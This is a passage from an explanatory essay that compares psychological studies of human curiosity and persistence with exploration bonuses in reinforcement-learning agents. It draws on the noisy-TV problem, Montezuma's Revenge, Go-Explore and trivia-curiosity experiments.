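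Everyone did 15 compulsory trials on each family and then 250 trials of their own choosing, for a flat payment of one dollar. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal. The table shows how each group divided its free trials.

| Group | Easiest | Second | Hardest learnable | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
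| Told to learn | 20.6% | 19.3% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| No goal | 33.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 23.4% |

The people who were told to learn spent the most time on the family that had no pattern to learn. The instructions may partly explain this, since they implied that every family had a pattern. The people without a goal slightly preferred the easiest family. None of the three bonuses would predict this preference, because an agent with any of them would soon stop being rewarded for visiting a family it could already predict. Even so, 52 of the 186 people without a goal mastered all three learnable families, meaning that they got at least 13 of 15 consecutive guesses right in each, compared with 88 of the 196 people who were told to learn.

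Ten and colleagues then asked what signal could explain each person's choices. They gave each family a utility:

utility = w₁ × percent correct + w₂ × learning progress

Percent correct is the share of right guesses in the person's last 15 trials with that family. Learning progress is the absolute difference between that share in the first ten of those trials and in the last nine. In the model, people choose families with higher utility more often. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each person and compared this model with three others, which used only percent correct, only learning progress, or random choice. They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models.

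The model with both percent correct and learning progress had an average AIC of 492, against 693 for random choice. It fit best for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others. On average, it beat each person's next-best model by about 22 AIC points, so adding learning progress to percent correct improved the fit by at least that much.

A gain of 22 points is modest when spread over 250 choices. The full model assigned a typical probability of about 0.38 to the family the person picked, compared with 0.25 for random choice. Without learning progress, that probability would have been at most about 0.36. So learning progress helps explain what people chose, but most of their choices remain unexplained.

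A better fit also doesn't show that people were seeking progress, because the weight on learning progress can be negative. The fit would improve just as much for a person who consistently avoided families where their performance was changing. After the researchers rescaled the weights to lie between −1 and 1, the weight on learning progress averaged 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the group told to learn, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Some people seem to have sought progress while others avoided it. The weight on percent correct averaged 0.26 in the group without a goal and −0.23 in the group told to learn, so the instruction to learn made people prefer families where they were often wrong, as a surprise bonus would.

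The people who did seek progress behaved much as the theory predicts. Among participants whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families. Only 35% did among those who mainly chose families where their percent correct was low, because they tended to drift to the random family after about 80 trials. The researchers grouped participants by their choices, so the comparison can't show that seeking progress caused the better results.

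The measure of progress is also imperfect because it counts chance streaks as progress. Someone guessing at random averages about 0.14 on this formula from streaks alone, while someone who has fully mastered a family scores zero. A person or program that followed this measure exactly would still prefer the random family to a mastered one, and would leave the random family only for one where its performance was changing faster.

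### People who chase uncertainty and novelty

Other experiments suggest that people want to resolve uncertainty even when there is no skill to improve. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan left people waiting beside pens, a few of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Participants who knew only that any pen might shock them clicked more pens than those who could tell from colored stickers which ones would.

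This favors a surprise or information-gain bonus but doesn't show which. If an unlabeled pen has an even chance of giving a shock, clicking it yields 1 bit of surprise and 1 bit of information about that pen. Clicking a labeled pen yields neither. A learning-progress bonus that compares recent errors with earlier ones can't be calculated for a pen that nobody has clicked yet.

The participants were also willing to be worse off to find out. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues) cites similar findings in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick and monkeys gave up juice for advance information about rewards. This is easy to reproduce in an agent. If a shock reduces task reward by 0.4 and the agent expects a 50% chance of one, it loses 0.2 on average by clicking, so it will click whenever β times the expected bonus is more than 0.2.

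Novelty may attract people even where there is little left to learn. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi and colleagues had people search for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that held no rewards. People kept exploring that region, and a novelty-seeking algorithm explained their choices better than one based on information gain. Novelty here means how rarely someone has encountered a situation, so it is a fourth kind of signal, closest to a bonus based on visit counts.

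Ten and colleagues found some sensitivity to learning progress, Hsee and Ruan's pen experiment supports uncertainty, and this last experiment supports novelty. These results could all be right. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six rewards in many artificial environments and found that the best reward depended on the environment and the goal of exploration. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering every situation and for building an accurate model. Novelty was best for visiting all situations evenly, which is useful if the world may change. An agent that combined information gain and novelty did close to the best possible on every measure. If people adjust what they seek to their circumstances, different experiments will find different signals, and no single bonus will match human choices everywhere.

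### Agents and noisy televisions

The random monsters and the random region are mild versions of the noisy TV problem, which Burda and colleagues made famous in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent a remote control. With the television there, an agent rewarded for prediction errors took much longer to learn its way through the maze. Later experiments test several bonuses in the same environments, so we can compare what each one attracts an agent to.

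Hou and colleagues took the idea for Learning Progress Monitoring partly from the monster experiment. They say people naturally monitor their progress and are therefore robust to noisy televisions. This overstates people's robustness, since participants told to learn chose the random family most often. But whether the bonus works in agents doesn't depend on how accurately it describes people.

The main test of Learning Progress Monitoring used a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. The agents saw the maze through camera images and received no task reward. One version of the maze had no noise, and another had a wall in the middle room that showed random pixels. In the third, whenever the agent chose to stand idle, the program replaced its view with a random photograph. Over ten runs, Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most places in both noisy versions, averaging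 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs. In the maze without noise, a bonus for situations that take a long time to reach from those already seen did best, averaging 1,276 places, slightly more than Learning Progress Monitoring's average of about 1,269.

A second test compares the three kinds of bonus more directly. It used MountainCar, in which a simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Hou and colleagues replaced the usual reward with three reward points in random positions. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

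| Bonus | What it resembles | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Surprise | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement | Information gain | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random Network Distillation | Novelty | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Without noise, surprise and disagreement did equally well, which is expected if surprise and information gain match in a deterministic world. With noise, the surprise agent hardly explored. Its learned features are supposed to ignore whatever the agent can't affect, but here the agent's own actions switched the noise on. Learning progress did better than disagreement in the noisy version, but this may be chance, because the standard deviations were 14.6 and 5.0 percentage points. Both bonuses beat surprise by a larger margin.

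Hou and colleagues also tested three Atari games with and without noise. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six conditions, and noise lowered its score by less than 5% in every game. But a game score mainly shows that a bonus is useful for a task, and is weaker evidence of what the agent was drawn to.

Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic paper measures attraction more directly, in a grid world with 30 rows and 30 columns. Each cell in the left half always displays the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, so a world model can learn it. Each cell in the right half displays a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts just inside the random half. Every agent had the same kind of world model. One agent moved at random, and the others used the same rule to learn from different rewards. The table gives each agent's share of time in the learnable half near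 the end of 35,000 steps, and its world model's final error on that half, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Time in learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (surprise) | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Error reduction from one update | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Random Network Distillation, given the agent's position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.59 |
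| Curiosity-Critic | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level supplied | 95.3% | 1.74 |

The surprise agent ended up staying in the static, and its world model learned almost nothing about the other half. The agent rewarded for improvement from a single update did better, but still spent less time in the learnable half than an agent moving at random. The fixed-step predictor had the same weakness with the coin. Curiosity-Critic, which used its estimate of unavoidable error as the baseline, strongly favored the learnable half.

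An agent's final error is a poor guide to what it prefers. The visit-count agent spent more time in the learnable half than the agent that moved randomly, but its world model ended up much worse. A version of Curiosity-Critic that used a lookup table instead of a network spent only 32.0% of its time in the learnable half near the end, about the same as the one-update agent, and still reached an error of 1.91.

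The experiment is strong evidence that the preference depends on the bonus. The agent had no marked preference for either half without a bonus, and otherwise identical agents went in opposite directions when given different bonuses. But the world was small and had no obstacles, so even random movement soon reached the learnable half, and Bhaskara and Wang had not yet tested their bonus in larger environments.

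People are less easily trapped than the surprise agent but less discriminating than the best learning-progress agents. Even the group told to learn spent only 63% of its free trials on the learnable families. The comparison is rough, because people had only 250 trials and could switch families without penalty.

### The puzzle and the answer

These results all concern where agents go, but the route a curious person takes also matters. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, argue that a bonus leads agents to take the wrong route. When an agent receives a bonus in some situation, its value estimate for that situation rises, so it tends to go back. They give the example of a picture of a mug with writing on it, part of which is out of sight. A reader who wants to know what the mug says will turn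 the page to see the other side instead of staring at the same picture, and will have no reason to look again after reading it.

They list three properties of this kind of curiosity. It is directed, meaning that people seek whatever they expect will answer their question. It ends when satisfied. It also leads to voluntary exposure, meaning that people learn to seek out situations that will make them curious, such as the beginning of a mystery novel.

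To show that an agent could have all three, Ady and colleagues built one in an 11 by 11 grid. The agent can move sideways, upward or diagonally upward, and from the top row it jumps back to the middle of the bottom row. There is no task reward. Whenever the agent reaches the center square, the program makes it "curious" and picks a target at random from the nine inner squares of the second row from the top.

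The agent has two value functions, which are tables of value estimates for the squares. The temporary one exists only while the agent is curious. It is zero at the target and negative elsewhere, falling with distance, so by always moving to a higher value the agent goes straight to the target. Then the program resets the whole table to zero. The persistent value function lasts throughout the experiment and guides the agent when it isn't curious. The agent updates it in proportion to

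δ = R + γV(x′) − [V(x) + V_curious(x)]

where x is the current square, x′ is the next one, R is the task reward (always zero here), γ is the discount factor, V is the persistent value and V_curious is the temporary one. Suppose that V is still zero everywhere and the temporary value of the center square is −5. Then δ is 0 + 0 − (0 − 5), or 5, so the persistent value of the center rises. At the target, the temporary value is zero, so the same calculation adds nothing.

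Ady and colleagues ran the agent 30 times for 5,000 steps each. The center square gained the most persistent value, and a trail of rising values led to it from below. The targets gained little. Over time, the agent moved more and more directly to the center, then to the target, then back around to the center. It had learned to seek the situation that made it curious, but not the places where its curiosity had ended.

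The researchers hard-coded the hardest part with a built-in module that made only the center square trigger curiosity and gave the agent the location of the square that would satisfy it. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't recognize a gap in its own knowledge or work out what would fill it. It also doesn't learn anything when it reaches the target. The center square produces random new targets forever, so an agent that keeps returning to it is somewhat like one that keeps pressing the button on a noisy TV. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce the right pattern of movement once something else has determined what the agent is curious about.

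Their objection is strongest against agents that learn only from rewards they have already received. Suppose such an agent happens to see the far side of the mug and receives a large information-gain bonus. Its value estimate for that view rises, and it may return several times before it learns that the view no longer brings a bonus.

An agent that plans can avoid this. Gruaz and colleagues' simulated agents learn how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and they use this model to calculate the value of an action:

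Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

P is the estimated probability that action a in situation s will lead to s′, R is the bonus for that transition, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The sum is over all possible next situations. The agent can therefore value information several steps away. Suppose it already knows the visible side of the mug and expects 3 bits of information from the far side. Walking around the table takes one step, looking takes another, and γ is 0.9. Staring at the near side for another step yields no information, while setting off at once is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. The agent therefore leaves the puzzling near side for the far side, even though the far side has never given it a bonus. After it has read the mug, it expects no more information there and has no reason to return.

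Such an agent might choose the mystery novel. It could learn very little from the first page, but opening the book has a high value if the agent's model predicts that reading on will lead to a lot of information. Ady and colleagues cite earlier work on planning agents as an attempt to supply the missing directedness, so their criticism applies more to how designers commonly use bonuses than to bonuses themselves.

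The planning agent still differs from a person in that it goes wherever it expects the most information. If a window with a view worth 4 bits is just as close as the far side of the mug, the agent will go to the window. A person who wants to know what the mug says may ignore the window, because the view won't answer that question. This difference affects where the agent goes, but whether it counts against calling the agent curious depends on whether curiosity must involve a question.

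### How far each bonus fills the job

A surprise bonus partly fills the role of drawing an agent to what is interesting. It attracts the agent to new things, and the attraction disappears when the bonus is removed. But the bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent can make sense of what it finds. People sometimes seek out high error rates too, as the group told to learn did, but surprise agents in the noise experiments gave up almost everything else for the noise.

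An information-gain bonus also partly fills the role of human interest, and comes closer. It accounts for the shock-pen result if it rewards learning facts about particular pens, and it can lead an agent that plans directly from a puzzle to its answer. Disagreement, which approximates information gain, held up fairly well in the noisy MountainCar test. This verdict is the least secure of the three, because the MountainCar test had no agent without a bonus and because people in the random region behaved more like novelty seekers.

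Learning-progress bonuses come closest to meeting Silvia's two conditions, but they still only partly fill the role of interest. Curiosity-Critic and Learning Progress Monitoring lead agents to what they can learn. The simple one-update version did worse than random movement, so the "partly filled" rating applies only to versions that deal with noise. The human evidence is also weaker than the monster study's title suggests, because the average participant gave progress almost no weight.

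If interest required only that something be new and learnable, the verdict for all three bonuses would be "filled", at least for the better versions of the last two. They fall short because people's interest also depends on what matters to them. A designer could multiply a bonus by an estimate of how relevant something is to the agent's goals, but none of the agents tested here had such a bonus.

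## Staying with a difficult task

Interest also affects how long people stay with whatever attracted them. In studies from 1974 that let people look at pictures for as long as they liked, interest explained an average of 44% of the variation in viewing time, and enjoyment explained 14%. For sounds, the figures were 78% and 10%. Looking at pictures is easy, but psychologists claim that interest also keeps people working when the work is tiring or they are making no progress. For an agent, the equivalent is a long series of steps that bring no reward until the end.

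### Tired students and a locked puzzle

In 2011, Thoman, Smith and Silvia published three experiments on whether interest restores effort in people who are worn out. They started from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that effort uses up.

In the first experiment, half of the 147 students spent 30 minutes on tedious questionnaires before the main task, and the other half did them at the end. Everyone received the same ten mystery passages. One group solved the mysteries. A second group searched the passages for underlined pleasant words, such as "butterfly", and wrote down what those words brought to mind. A third listed underlined neutral words, such as "when". Afterwards, everyone wrote a story about a picture, and the researchers counted the words to measure persistence. The design separated interest from good mood fairly well, since the mystery solvers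 were more interested than the others but in no better mood than the neutral group.

The second experiment tired out 76 students with 15 minutes of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word for a different color. They then did one of the same three tasks, followed by difficult anagrams. In the third, 123 students did the Stroop task, wrote about an interesting event, a happy event or their morning routine, and went back to the Stroop task for as long as they could stand it.

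| Measure of persistence | After interest | After positive mood | After neutral task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in story (tired students only) | 122 | 86 | 49 |
| Minutes on anagrams | 10.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Minutes on second Stroop task | 8.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

The earlier task accounted for 19% of the variation in persistence in the second experiment and 5% in the third. In both experiments, the interest group persisted longer than the positive-mood group, by about half a standard deviation if the groups were equal in size. The mysteries took more effort than the word searches and left people feeling less competent, so the interested students weren't simply better rested or more confident.

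Two replication projects, published in 2016 and 2021, had many laboratories run the same ego depletion experiments, and both found effects close to zero. This undermines the idea that interest refills a resource. Thoman, Smith and Silvia had already conceded that interest might just make people more willing to carry on. Their evidence that only tired people benefit was also weak, because it came only from the first experiment, where the interaction between tiredness and task barely reached significance. The finding that people persisted longer after something interesting doesn't depend on the theory, but it comes from small groups, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

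These experiments also measured persistence at something other than the interesting task, so Harry Harlow's monkeys are a more direct case. In 1950 he gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened only if they worked six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. Nagel (2023) recounts in *Lecture 2* that they kept at it until they could solve it with high accuracy, and that Harlow thought their learning curve looked just like that of animals working for food or water. Each catch that came loose may have encouraged them to try the next, but they kept working without any reward from the experimenter.

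### Does effort make people less curious?

If curiosity is the anticipation of a reward, it should be weaker when the answer takes more work, because people value other rewards less when they have to wait or work for them. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 419 American adults, who read trivia questions, learned how much effort each answer would take, and rated their curiosity from 1 to 7.

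In the first experiment, participants had to press a key 15 or 60 times to see the answer, which took about 3 or 12 seconds. In the second, they uncovered the answer letter by letter with the same total number of presses, and rated their curiosity after the first letter. In the third, they had nine seconds to solve an easy or a hard word-search puzzle, and saw the answer only if they succeeded. In the last two experiments, Liquin let about half of the participants skip the work and the answer. The curiosity ratings below come from participants who couldn't skip.

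| Participants | Curiosity, low effort | Curiosity, high effort | Answers sought, low effort | Answers sought, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 students | 3.53 | 3.56 | – | – |
| 174 adults online | 4.36 | 4.20 | 4.87 of 10 | 4.08 of 10 |
| 163 students | 4.18 | 4.17 | 9.08 of 10 | 8.03 of 10 |

Effort made people less likely to seek the answer but had no clear effect on how curious they said they were. In the first and third experiments, the data were more than 100 times as likely if effort had no effect on curiosity as if it had one. The second experiment was less clear, with a ratio of 29, and the small difference in curiosity came mainly from people who were sure they already knew the answer.

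Curiosity still affected what people did. In the second experiment, participants who could skip sought the answer 5% of the time when they rated their curiosity 1, and 83% of the time when they rated it 7. So people seem to weigh curiosity against effort when deciding whether to continue, without becoming less curious.

The extra effort was either a few seconds of key presses or a harder puzzle, and neither was related to the question. Liquin points out that effort may matter more when it indicates how hard something is to learn, as in organic chemistry. She also cites evidence that people engage more with mentally demanding tasks when the tasks offer a chance of progress.

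### Bonuses that lie many steps ahead

An agent can get through unrewarded steps because its value estimates include bonuses it expects later. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, then

value now = γᵏ × bonus

for a bonus k steps away. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 that is a hundred steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If nothing else on offer is worth more than that, the agent sets off. Halfway there, the bonus is worth about 0.61, so the agent has even less reason to turn back.

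This gives an agent something like the pattern in Liquin's experiments. Suppose each key press is one step and the answer brings a bonus of 1. The bonus is the same whether the answer takes 15 presses or 60, but its discounted value at the start is 0.86 for 15 presses and 0.55 for 60. An agent with an alternative worth 0.7 will do the 15 presses and skip the 60. But the agent only accounts for delay, so 60 hard presses count the same as 60 easy ones unless the designer subtracts a penalty for each action.

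The agent first has to learn these values. When the simplest kind of learner finds a bonus at the end of a corridor, it raises its estimate only for the last step. On the next run it raises the estimate for the step before, and so on, so the start of a hundred-step corridor gains value only after about a hundred runs. If the bonus equals 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, it will have shrunk from 1 to 0.1 by the hundredth visit, so most of it will be gone by the time the agent has learned to set off for it.

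Practical agents avoid much of this delay by learning from many steps at once. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained theirs on stretches of 128 steps. They also let the expected bonuses continue into the next game after the agent loses. If the value estimate stopped at "game over", a risky jump would look like a bad choice, because losing would wipe out every future bonus. In their example, Alice tries a tricky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to play through the beginning again. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms with this change, which is a simple form of persisting after failure.

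### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player searches a labyrinth for keys and treasure. To reach the first key, the player has to follow a precise path along ladders and a rope and jump over a skull. An agent acting at random gets the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this game and five others where rewards are rare. Some agents received only the game's reward, while others also received either the Random Network Distillation bonus, for novelty, or a surprise bonus. The table gives their average scores at the end of training.

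| Game | No bonus | Random Network Distillation | Surprise | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

With the Random Network Distillation bonus, the agent scored more than three times as much on *Montezuma's Revenge* as without a bonus. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Even agents that never received the game's reward consistently found more than half the rooms. This is good evidence that a bonus can help an agent get through long stretches without reward, because the agents without one had the same learning algorithm and game reward. But the bonus made little difference in three of the six games tested,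 and a score doesn't measure how long an agent kept at any one obstacle.

Later agents have far surpassed these scores. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, which averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. When the researchers also gave it relevant features, such as the player's position and keys, it averaged 1,731,645, beating the human record of 1.2 million. Go-Explore did this without an exploration bonus, so it is not a straightforward successor to the earlier agents.

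### Bonuses that run out too soon

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to address two weaknesses of earlier agents. They call the first detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising place it has already reached. For example, an agent at a fork between two long corridors might explore 60 steps of the left one, using up the bonuses along the way, then happen to turn right and spend a long time there. The left corridor is still unexplored from step 61 onward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a perfect value estimate at the fork would still give bonuses 60 steps away about 55% of their full weight, since 0.99⁶⁰ is about 0.55. But training on the right corridor may overwrite what the agent's network learned about getting back to the far end of the left one, and no bonuses remain along the way to lead it there.

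*Go-Explore* (2019) compares agents that use exploration bonuses to someone searching a house with a flashlight, whose narrow beam moves from one area to another. It compares its own method to turning on the lights in one room after another until the whole house is lit.

The second weakness is derailment. Agents usually explore by adding some randomness to their actions, even while returning to a promising place. If 5% of actions are random and any one of them would be fatal, an agent has less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 steps. Ecoffet and colleagues think this is why a bonus failed on a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. An agent with a visit-count bonus received extra reward for touching the object. After a billion frames of training, the agent still couldn't grasp the object reliably and had never completed the task, while Go-Explore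 found ways to complete it in a fiftieth of the training.

Some tasks also require more patience than a bonus produces. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To open the last two doors, the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for using them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for reaching the final room was too small to make the agent save the keys, and it did so only rarely, by accident.

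### Bonuses that never run out

A noisy TV causes the reverse problem. The surprise agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would see next.

Discounting explains why this trap is so strong. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at every step forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, while a single bonus of 1 a hundred steps away is worth 0.37. An agent that compares the two correctly will therefore stay at the doorway.

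The agent at the doorway is in a sense more persistent than any person, but it makes no headway, while a person who keeps trying at a puzzle usually expects to get somewhere. The Random Network Distillation agent had a milder habit. Once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations remained rare in its experience and so continued to earn it a bonus.

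### Returning to the frontier

Go-Explore deals with detachment by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones together. It picks a situation from the archive, returns to it, explores from there with random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. One version can return by reloading a saved state of the game. A second version returns using a policy trained to reach chosen places. This second version averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the added features, so the method doesn't depend on reloading.

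In Go-Explore, the agent persists because of an archive of places it has reached and a rule for choosing which one to return to. In one version, the rule resembles a bonus because it favors places with unvisited neighbors, but the agent never receives this preference as reward. Without the archive, the agent would have no way to resume where it left off. By the test for realizers, a component other than a bonus fills the role of persistence here.

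A repair can also work alongside intrinsic motivation. In *First Go, then Post-Explore* (2022), Yang, Moerland and colleagues studied agents that set their own goals and practice reaching them. They compared agents that kept exploring after reaching a goal with otherwise identical agents that did not. The agents that kept exploring reached more varied situations and performed better. In *When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022), they also let agents adjust when to continue exploring and for how long, which helped further. All the agents set their own goals, so the improvement came from continuing to explore after reaching them.

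Never Give Up, a method from 2020, instead renews part of the bonus. It rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already met in the current episode, and clears its record of them when a new episode begins. A route through familiar rooms therefore earns reward again in each episode, and can lead the agent back to the unexplored part. The agent's persistence still comes from the bonus, with help from the memory used to compute it. The drawback is that the agent keeps receiving reward for places it already knows well, whereas people's interest fades with mastery.

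People seem to combine the memory used in Go-Explore with the bonus used in Random Network Distillation, while each method has only one of the two. Someone who leaves a crossword for lunch remembers which corner they were stuck on and goes straight back to it. They need to care about the unsolved clues, but the solved ones don't have to become interesting again.

### Plateaus and verdicts

The three bonuses differ more sharply when a task is frustrating. A person stuck on a proof may make no progress for an hour and still be interested, and interest is supposed to counteract the urge to give up. A learning-progress bonus is zero during that hour. The agent will continue only if it estimates that progress is likely later, perhaps because it eventually made progress on similar problems. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.99, a breakthrough worth 1 that is 200 steps away is worth only 0.13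 now. An easy task that offers steady progress of 0.01 per step is worth nearly 1 if the progress lasts long enough, so the agent switches to it.

Liquin's results suggest that human curiosity differs from a learning-progress bonus. Participants were just as curious about an answer when they had to solve a hard puzzle to get it as when the puzzle was easy, although they solved only 42% of the hard puzzles they attempted, compared with 95% of the easy ones. She tentatively proposes that curiosity tracks how much a person would learn from the answer, not how much they are likely to learn in practice. A learning-progress bonus rewards only learning that actually happens, so it partly fills the role of keeping someone at a task. It should sustain effort while the agent is improving, but it is weakest when progress plateaus, which is when a person most needs interest. This conclusion is based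 on how the bonus works, because none of these experiments compared persistence with and without it.

An information-gain bonus also partly fills the role, though the evidence is again mainly theoretical. An agent that plans ahead can work toward a distant answer even if it learns nothing on the way, and it has no reason to keep watching random noise once it knows the probabilities. It would give up on a hard problem if it no longer expected to learn anything from it, which seems reasonable and similar to what people do. But it would also drop the problem whenever it expected to learn more, and sooner, from something else.

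The direct evidence on surprise bonuses is mixed. A surprise bonus raised the score on *Venture* from 0 to 1,712, so it can sustain an agent through long unrewarded stretches. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent did worse with the bonus than without it. The bonus partly fills the role of interest, but continued prediction error keeps the agent going whether or not it is making progress.

None of the three has been shown to produce the carry-over that Thoman, Smith and Silvia reported, in which interest in one task helps people persist at another. A bonus raises the value of whatever leads to more bonus, and nothing in the formula would make an agent work longer at an unrelated, tedious task afterwards. If later experiments confirm the effect in people, then interest has a function that these bonuses don't serve.

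## Losing interest after mastery

Someone who kept working on a puzzle after solving it would learn nothing more from it and might never start another. Interest usually prevents this by fading, as it did slightly among the boys in Parramatta once they had an explanation for the freezing water. But some people spend fifty years studying birds or playing chess and become more interested the more they know. An agent that stops receiving a bonus for whatever it has mastered may therefore reproduce the way interest fades without reproducing the way it can grow with knowledge.

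### The information gap

The information-gap theory is the best-known explanation of why curiosity ends. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone notices a gap in their knowledge. Loewenstein wanted to explain, among other things, why curiosity can be intense but short-lived, and why satisfying it is often disappointing.

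The gap is between what a person knows and what they want to know, and noticing it takes some knowledge. Someone who can name three of the fifty US state capitals will probably think about the three they know, while someone who can name 47 will think about the three they are missing. According to *The Psychology of Curiosity*, Smus's summary of Loewenstein's article, curiosity falls as the gap closes but can rise again when the person starts wanting to know more and feels ignorant again.

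Golman and Loewenstein later gave the theory a formula. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, a review of seven theories of how curiosity depends on knowledge, present it in roughly this form:

curiosity = w × H

H is the person's uncertainty about the answer, and w is the attention or importance they give the question. Suppose someone asks which planet is the hottest. A person who finds Venus and Mercury equally likely has 1 bit of uncertainty. A person who barely knows the planets might find all eight equally likely, which is 3 bits, but care much less. If w is 1 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, their curiosity, wH, is 1 and 0.6 respectively. When they learn that the answer is Venus, H drops to zero, and so does their curiosity, whatever the value of w.

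Experiments with trivia questions fit this pattern. Kang and colleagues asked people to rate their curiosity about 40 questions and their confidence that they knew the answers. Curiosity was highest when confidence was moderate. Other groups have replicated the result.

*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people learn how much they know. Adults took a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana, with three questions on each of six subtopics, and then chose whether to read or skip a chapter on each subtopic. Before each choice, half of the participants saw a bar showing their knowledge of that subtopic as 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, based on the quiz. The first experiment had 501 participants, and the second had 511, who knew another quiz would follow. The table shows how the bar changed the odds that someone would read a chapter,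 compared with people who had the same score but saw no bar. A value above 1 means the bar made reading more likely.

| Score | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 2.50 (not significant) |
| 33% | 3.18 | 8.33 |
| 67% | 1.19 (not significant) | 3.67 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Telling people they knew everything reduced the odds of reading by almost four fifths in both experiments. The results for low scores are less clear, because few people scored 0%. In the first experiment, people who saw the bar read about as much at 0% as at 33%, and less at higher scores, so the predicted peak at moderate knowledge didn't appear. The main analysis also left out everyone who read all six chapters or none, more than half of the participants in the first experiment.

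Among people who saw no bar, those with high scores were about as likely to read as those with low scores. Believing that they knew the subtopic, and not just knowing it, seems to have reduced people's interest. But an exploration bonus shrinks when the agent's predictions improve, even if the agent has no belief about how much it knows.

### Leaving when progress stops

People usually have no display of what they know, so they need some other sign that it is time to move on. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people use their own learning progress as that sign. In the experiment, 55 students played hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. On each turn, a character hid behind a long hedge, the student clicked where they thought it was, and the character reappeared. The students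 received no reward for good guesses and no hints about where the characters would hide, and they could switch characters whenever they liked.

Each character hid around a particular spot, which sometimes moved. For one character, the hiding places were widely scattered but the spot rarely moved. For another, there was little scatter but the spot moved often. The third was in between. The researchers fitted a learning model to the students' guesses and used it to estimate progress on each turn:

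progress = error on the previous turn − error on the latest turn

As progress fell, students became more likely to leave. A one-standard-deviation increase in progress lowered the odds of leaving by about 12%. Familiarity with the character made no significant difference (p = .09). Time since the last switch, which the researchers included to capture random switching, predicted leaving much more strongly than progress did.

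Although progress better explained when students left a character, novelty mattered more in their choice of the next one. An increase of one standard deviation in a character's relative novelty multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for the progress the model predicted the student would make with it. The effect of novelty weakened over the course of the game.

Chance can easily distort this measure of progress. Suppose a student has found a character's usual spot and always clicks there, and the scatter produces errors of 5, 1 and 4. Progress is +4 and then −3, although the student has learned nothing on either turn. Some students may simply have left after an unlucky miss. Progress is also low both when a student has mastered a character and when they are failing to learn it. The students' errors didn't fall at all for the character with the most scatter, which was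 also the one they liked least.

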